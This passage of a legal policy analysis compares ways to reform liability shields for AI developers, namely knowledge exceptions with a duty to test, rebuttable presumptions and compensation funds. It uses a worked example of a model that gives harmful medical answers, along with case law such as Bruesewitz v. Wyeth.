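A law can also withdraw protection from a developer that knew of a serious risk and hid it or did nothing about it. The contractor defense in *Boyle* has a narrower version of this condition, requiring a supplier to warn the government about dangers it knows of.

In the human-ratings example, a duty to disclose would accomplish little, since the whole field already knows about the newer method. The second part of the exception would matter more, because the developer kept the old method even though its engineers knew of a safer one. The developer could lose its protection if they also knew that the old method posed a serious risk. Under an exact standard, applying for permission to switch could count as doing something, which would give a shielded developer a financial reason to apply that it otherwise lacks.

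A serious side effect of the exception is that a developer can keep its protection by not finding out about a danger. In the worked example, the newer method costs $5 million more a year and the old one causes $20 million of expected harm. Suppose the developer does not yet know about the danger, and a $1 million study would reveal both the danger and the solution. The shield covers both methods, and a developer that loses the shield pays for all the harm. The table shows what each choice would cost the developer in a year.

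| Choice | Complete shield | Shield with a knowledge exception | Knowledge exception and a duty to test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do no study | $0 | $0 | $20 million |
| Do the study, keep the old method | $1 million | $21 million | $21 million |
| Do the study, switch | $6 million | $6 million | $6 million |

With the exception alone, the developer does best by not studying the problem. If failing to test also removes its protection, its cheapest choice is to test and switch methods.

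These figures assume that victims can always prove what happened. If they sometimes fail, a developer that has done the study still does better by switching as long as victims have more than a 25 percent chance of recovering damages. Testing is worthwhile for a developer only if victims have more than a 30 percent chance of recovering from one that skipped it. The second condition should be easier to meet because, if developers must file their test results, anyone can see who has not filed, whereas a victim may need internal messages to prove what a developer knew.

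A developer can satisfy a vague duty to test by running weak tests that find nothing, but an exact duty becomes outdated along with the rest of the rule. The FDA's discussion paper suggests ways to keep tests useful after a product is on sale, including repeating benchmarks and having clinicians review samples of its output. In the human-ratings example, doctors reviewing a random sample of the model's medical answers might catch the confident errors that ordinary raters had approved. The law could also require a new test whenever outside researchers publish credible evidence of a danger.

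Legislators would have to decide whose knowledge counts as the company's. At a large company, some employee has probably worried in writing about almost every risk, so the protection would be worth little if one such message were enough to remove it. Counting only what executives knew would give employees a reason not to tell them about risks. A reasonable compromise would be to count what the staff responsible for safety knew, and to require the company to send those staff any reports of danger from other employees and from users.

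If the developer deals with a federal agency, Congress should put the exception for deceiving the agency in the federal statute and say that injured people can rely on it in court, because a state-law exception might fail under *Buckman*.

### A rebuttable presumption instead of immunity

A legislature could instead give compliant developers a rebuttable presumption, like the one Michigan has for products in general or the one California's SB 813 proposed in 2025. A developer that ignores a known improvement could still be held liable, so it would have some reason to adopt the improvement.

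A presumption of reasonable care may change little in a negligence case, because the plaintiff already has to prove that the developer was careless. It would matter more in a strict liability case, or if the law required stronger proof than usual to overcome it. Each increase in the required proof lowers the victim's chance of recovering damages, which weakens the developer's incentive to improve.

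Legislators can reduce the uncertainty by specifying what overcomes the presumption. One possibility is proof that a practical and safer method was available for at least a year and that the developer knew or should have known about it. Including "should have known" removes the incentive to avoid learning about safer methods. The law should also extend the presumption to the newer method. In the worked example, a developer whose victims had a 40 percent chance of recovering damages would switch only if it kept the presumption.

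The drawback is that a developer cannot be sure of ending a case early. Resolving a dispute over whether a method was practical usually requires experts and internal documents, so an innocent developer may still pay for years of litigation.

### A compensation fund

Congress took a different approach to childhood vaccines. Manufacturers pay a tax on their vaccines, which funds a program that compensates injured people without requiring them to prove fault. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The National Childhood Vaccine Injury Act and Preemption*, injured people must seek compensation from the program before suing.

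In *Bruesewitz v. Wyeth*, the Supreme Court (2011) held that the act blocks claims about a vaccine's design even if a different design would have avoided the injury. The act bars suits over side effects that were "unavoidable" even though the maker prepared the vaccine properly and gave proper warnings. Justice Scalia, quoted in the ABA Journal's *Vaccine Design Defect Claims in State Courts Are Pre-Empted by Federal Law*, read "unavoidable" to include any side effect that remains after proper manufacture and warning. Justices Sotomayor and Ginsburg dissented.

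Scalia described the act as an exchange in which manufacturers fund the compensation program and avoid expensive lawsuits. He thought that taxing them while leaving them open to design claims "would hardly coax them back into the market". The exchange is fairer to victims than the AI shields legislators have proposed, which offer no compensation.

The tax's weakness is that it does not rise if a manufacturer keeps using an inferior design. The Court expected federal agencies to prompt improvements. But Scalia also observed, in a passage quoted by Courthouse News, that no FDA regulation explained how the agency judges a vaccine's safety and effectiveness. An AI fund with a flat tax would likewise leave developers dependent on the regulator to prompt improvements.

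The government could instead charge each developer according to the harm its own models cause. In the worked example, a developer would then switch methods, just as it would under full liability. With a flat tax of any size, it would save $5 million by keeping its current method.

A fund for AI would also be harder to run than one for vaccines. A vaccine fund covers a known list of products and can study which injuries each one tends to cause. AI models can contribute to injuries, fraud, suicides and lost property, often together with other causes. A fund limited to physical injuries from medical advice would be easier to run, and it would cover the user in the human-ratings example. The user would still have to show that the advice caused the injury, but not that a better training method was available.

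### The options in the human-ratings example

Suppose the developer has a complete shield for following the required method, and a legislature adds or substitutes one of these options.

| Option | Does the developer gain by switching? | What it can no longer be sure of |
|---|---|---|
| Protect any method that is at least as safe | No, but switching no longer costs it the shield | Whether others will accept its proof of safety |
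| Switch first and notify later | No, unless it is liable for staying | Whether the regulator will reverse the change |
| Approve a plan in advance | No, and the plan probably does not cover the newer method | Very little |
| Update or end the protection automatically | Yes, once the old method is about to lose protection | How long its current method will stay protected |
| Remove protection for known risks, with a duty to test | Yes | Whether a jury will think it knew enough to act |
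| Replace the shield with a presumption | Yes, if victims recover often enough | Whether it can avoid a trial |
| Replace lawsuits with a fund | Yes, if its payments depend on its own record | How much it will pay each year |

The first three options remove obstacles, and the other four can give developers a motive, so a good law would combine both kinds. For instance, it could protect the required method and any method at least as safe, let developers switch 30 days after giving notice, and withdraw protection from developers that failed to test or ignored a serious risk.

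Under that law, the developer in the example would have to test its medical answers. If the tests showed a serious risk, the developer could give notice and adopt the newer method a month later without losing its protection. If it kept the old method anyway, the injured user could sue, and the engineers' messages would be important evidence.

The developer could still be certain that if it tested properly and acted promptly on what it found, it would owe nothing for a danger its tests had missed. It would lose only the assurance that following the original protocol was enough. Testing costs would burden small developers most, so the law might limit the duty to companies whose models reach many users or give medical advice.

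The combination would not help a user injured by a danger that careful testing had missed. That user could not sue and would need a fund to recover anything.
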